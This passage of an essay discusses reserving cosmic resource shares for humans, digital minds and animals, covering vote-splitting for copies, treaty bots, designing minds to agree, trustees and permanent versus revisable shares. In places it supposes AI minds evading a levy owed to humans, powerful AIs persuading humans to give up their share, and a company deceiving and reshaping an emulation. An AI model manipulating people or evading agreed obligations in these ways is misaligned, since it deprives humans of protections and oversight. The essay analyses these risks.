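Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who creates copies might have to share a vote with them. A million digital minds would then share a million votes, however often they copied themselves. The rule passes the same fairness test as limits on copying, since humans who could duplicate themselves would want it too. But designers could get around it by building new minds that aren't copies of anyone. The rule is also hard on a copy that has lived its own life for centuries and has a thousandth of a vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*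 (2025) treats leaving rational beings with no say over the arrangements they live under as a wrong.

A less drastic rule would give every mind a full vote on most matters but require each kind's separate consent to any cut in its share. *Artificial Persons* goes further, raising the possibility of humans and artificial persons living as two peoples under separate constitutions, perhaps with individuals free to choose between them.

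Enforcing limits on copying requires access to private computers, since a population explosion could happen inside one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital inspector, which would report any crimes and discard its memories of everything else. To enforce agreements over long periods, they propose *treaty bots*, AI systems built to uphold a treaty. Exact copies of a bot could travel with every group of settlers and apply the same terms everywhere.

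Each side would have to trust the treaty bot. The two could build it together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. Or the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it. This works only if the less capable side can build a good enough bot, and many treaties would need one with at least human-level intelligence. Humans would therefore have to build theirs before the gap in capability between them and other minds grows too large, which is also when they know least about what the treaty should contain. Treaty bots can enforce tyranny as reliably as minority rights, and a bot intelligent enough for the work may itself be a moral patient with views about its job.

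Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who design their successors to want the same. Small failures to pass on this support would add up. If 99.9% of each generation's support survives into the next, support falls from 100% to two thirds in about 405 generations. If economic pressure leads to a new generation every month, that takes about 34 years. More exact copying would slow the decline but also make it harder for the population to learn from its mistakes.

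Competition could also wear down support, because minds that evade the levy for humans have more to spend on descendants. Small guarantees would lose support more slowly this way, since evading a small levy brings little advantage. If each lineage grows in proportion to the resources it keeps, one that evades a 0.01% levy takes about 7,000 rounds of growth to double in size relative to those that pay, while one that evades a 10% levy takes about seven.

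### Designing minds to agree

Creating voters in order to win their votes looks like cheating, even when the cause is good. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with shaping children. We accept that parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to genetic engineering that fixed a child's inclinations before birth, because it would bypass her own mind and will.

They see two differences in the digital case. First, a human child has default inclinations that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers may have to choose some preferences for any mind they build. Second, an engineered child might have deeper wishes that conflict with the added one, and so suffer guilt or frustration. A digital mind might have no such conflict if its designers gave it a light preference for respecting humans' interests that didn't interfere with its other projects.

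Pruss (2026) objects on Kantian grounds to making digital persons at all. He argues that fixing a person's basic purposes controls her in a way we have no right to, even if our aim is for her to live freely. If he is right, making minds that care nothing for humans is as objectionable as making minds that respect the human share. His argument therefore gives a civilization that will create digital persons anyway no reason to avoid making ones that respect the human share.

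Much of the debate is about designing AIs to be servants. Petersen defends designing robots that want to serve human ends in *The ethics of robot servitude*. Bales (2024) replies in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) opposes designing AI persons who reliably share human goals and never act against human interests, on the grounds that a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put her own interests first. But a mind that leaves 0.01% of resources to humans and does what it likes with the rest is more like a taxpayer than a servant, so these objections have little force against a small guarantee, though they have more against a large one.

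Making the guarantee permanent is a bigger problem. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* discusses Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by Schwitzgebel and Garza. Its designers gave it a longing to plunge into the Sun and send back data, and it joyfully approves of having been made this way. One objection to creating such a mind is that it may have no opportunity to reflect on and change its values. Denying the digital majority that opportunity would wrong them, but if they have it, they may decide that the human share is a waste. As long as they are free to change their minds, the guarantee is only as secure as the arguments for it.

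The training may be worse than the result. In the same paper, an imaginary company trains an emulation called Emma. When she starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. It might try to justify this by getting her consent, but she can't have consented to the process that produces her consent. She also isn't properly informed, because the company deceives her throughout.

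Bostrom and Shulman don't think designing AIs with particular motivations is generally wrong, but they deny that informed consent is enough to protect even very capable AIs, particularly when somebody has engineered that consent. Employers could copy one unusually compliant individual many times, creating an enormous exploited underclass. So the minds' agreement can't show that the human share is fair. A better test is whether the share would be fair to minds that nobody had designed to accept it. If it would, designing minds to respect it is like bringing up children to obey just laws.

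*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a right for digital people to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that have objected to being reloaded. This would help keep a guarantee in place, because without the ban a government could delete every dissenter, restore an earlier copy and try again until the whole population agreed.

### Who holds an animal's share

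Animals can't argue, vote or sign treaties as humans and digital minds can, so somebody else has to manage any galaxies reserved for them. The natural candidate is a trustee with a legal duty to use those galaxies for the animals' benefit. The trustee would first have to decide what benefits them. As with the frogs discussed earlier, the most humane policy might be to have far fewer animals, which a trustee who loves wilderness would never choose.

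Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* gives a reason to distrust human representatives. It discusses *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had much longer to think. Under this proposal, animals would count only as far as those idealized humans cared about them. Moret compares this to an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive of the company that built it. Everyone else would have to hope that the people included cared about them, and factory farming suggests that animals have less reason for hope than excluded humans would.

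A trustee would partly help, because a legal duty doesn't depend on affection. But humans would still define the duty, appoint the trustee and decide whether to punish a breach.

Moret proposes directly including every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. The AI would model each mind, work out what an idealized version of it would want, and act on the combined result. It would add new beings only once they existed. If it counted the beings it expected to create, it could fill the world with minds whose wishes were trivially easy to satisfy. The beings already included would decide which minds come into existence, and Moret expects them to foresee this danger.

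Moret's proposal gives animals influence over every galaxy but guarantees neither them nor humans any particular one. Moret answers the worry that predators would want violence by saying that their victims' wishes would count heavily against it. Humans could be outweighed in a similar way. If there are ten quintillion insects, and each sentient being's wishes count equally, insects outweigh 8 billion humans by more than a billion to one. Moret doubts that including animals would harm humans, but he admits that we have no idea what an idealized squirrel would want. A trustee can at least start from what we know, such as that injured animals need treatment.

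Mistakes would also spread further under Moret's proposal, because a flaw in the goals of an AI that runs everything affects every share, while a bad trustee ruins only one. Moret worries that an AI might value digital minds, create vast numbers of them and fail to detect their suffering, or that a sign error might make it maximize the opposite of what every being wants. He adds that pressing for full inclusion against powerful opponents could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. He doesn't claim that his proposal is the best one to try in practice.

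Minds that don't exist yet also need trustees. A trustee for future AI minds could help design them, and would be strongly tempted to make them content to let the trustee keep the galaxies set aside for them. To prevent this, whoever designs these minds shouldn't also hold their share.

### Permanent and revisable shares

Treaty bots could make a division of the universe permanent, which would protect it from later prejudice but also preserve any mistakes. Moret remarks that it would have been a tragedy if an ancient or medieval civilization had imposed its values on the whole future. Bostrom and Shulman similarly advise against making too many specific choices permanent early on, especially ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them.

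If a share is revisable, a civilization can change it in response to evidence, such as by giving a kind of mind's galaxies to others if research showed that it felt nothing. But persuasive arguments could also lead the civilization to abolish a share wrongly. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, so humans might even vote to give up their own share. Repeated reviews make this more likely. Suppose a civilization reviews the human share once a century, each review has an independent 1% chance of wrongly abolishing it, and nobody can restore it afterwards. The share then has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000.

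We can state the choice more exactly. Let *p* be the probability that a share is justified, *e* the chance that reviews would wrongly abolish a justified share, and *c* the chance that they would abolish an unjustified one. Let *A* be the harm of losing a justified share and *K* the harm of keeping an unjustified one. If these harms have a common scale, making the share permanent is better when

*p* × *e* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *K*

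With *p* at 60%, *e* at 20% and *c* at 90%, permanence is better if *A* is more than three times *K*.

Shrinking the share reduces the harm *K* far more than the harm *A*. On a linear view, *K* is proportional to the share, so reserving one galaxy by mistake does one two-billionth of the harm of reserving 10% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, 10% of all resources is about 97% as good for humans as having everything, and the Milky Way alone is about 70% as good. One permanent galaxy therefore secures most of what humans have to lose, and does very little harm if reserving it turns out to be a mistake.

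This suggests a small permanent core for each kind, with the rest of its share open to review. The core also makes later errors easier to correct, because if reviewers abolish the larger share and regret it a thousand years later, there will still be humans to give it back to. The core would need its own treaty bots, because a single galaxy surrounded by billions of others couldn't defend itself. Its existence should be permanent, but the rules on how its owners use it should stay open to change so that later generations can tighten the limits on cruelty.

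The rules for the reviewable part could allow a kind's share to be reduced only for certain reasons, such as new evidence about its moral status, and not because the majority's preferences have changed. They could also require three reviews in a row to agree. If each review has an independent 1% chance of error, the risk of wrongful abolition falls to one in a million. But one prejudice might last through all three reviews, and the risk would then be close to 1% again.

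A civilization could make the errors more independent by consulting minds from different periods. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a digital mind observe the effects of changes to it and veto those changes. A civilization could likewise wake archived citizens from several centuries and require most of them to approve before it abolished a share. The oldest would bring old prejudices, but they wouldn't have heard the latest arguments for taking the humans' galaxies, so someone would have to make those arguments to them from the beginning.
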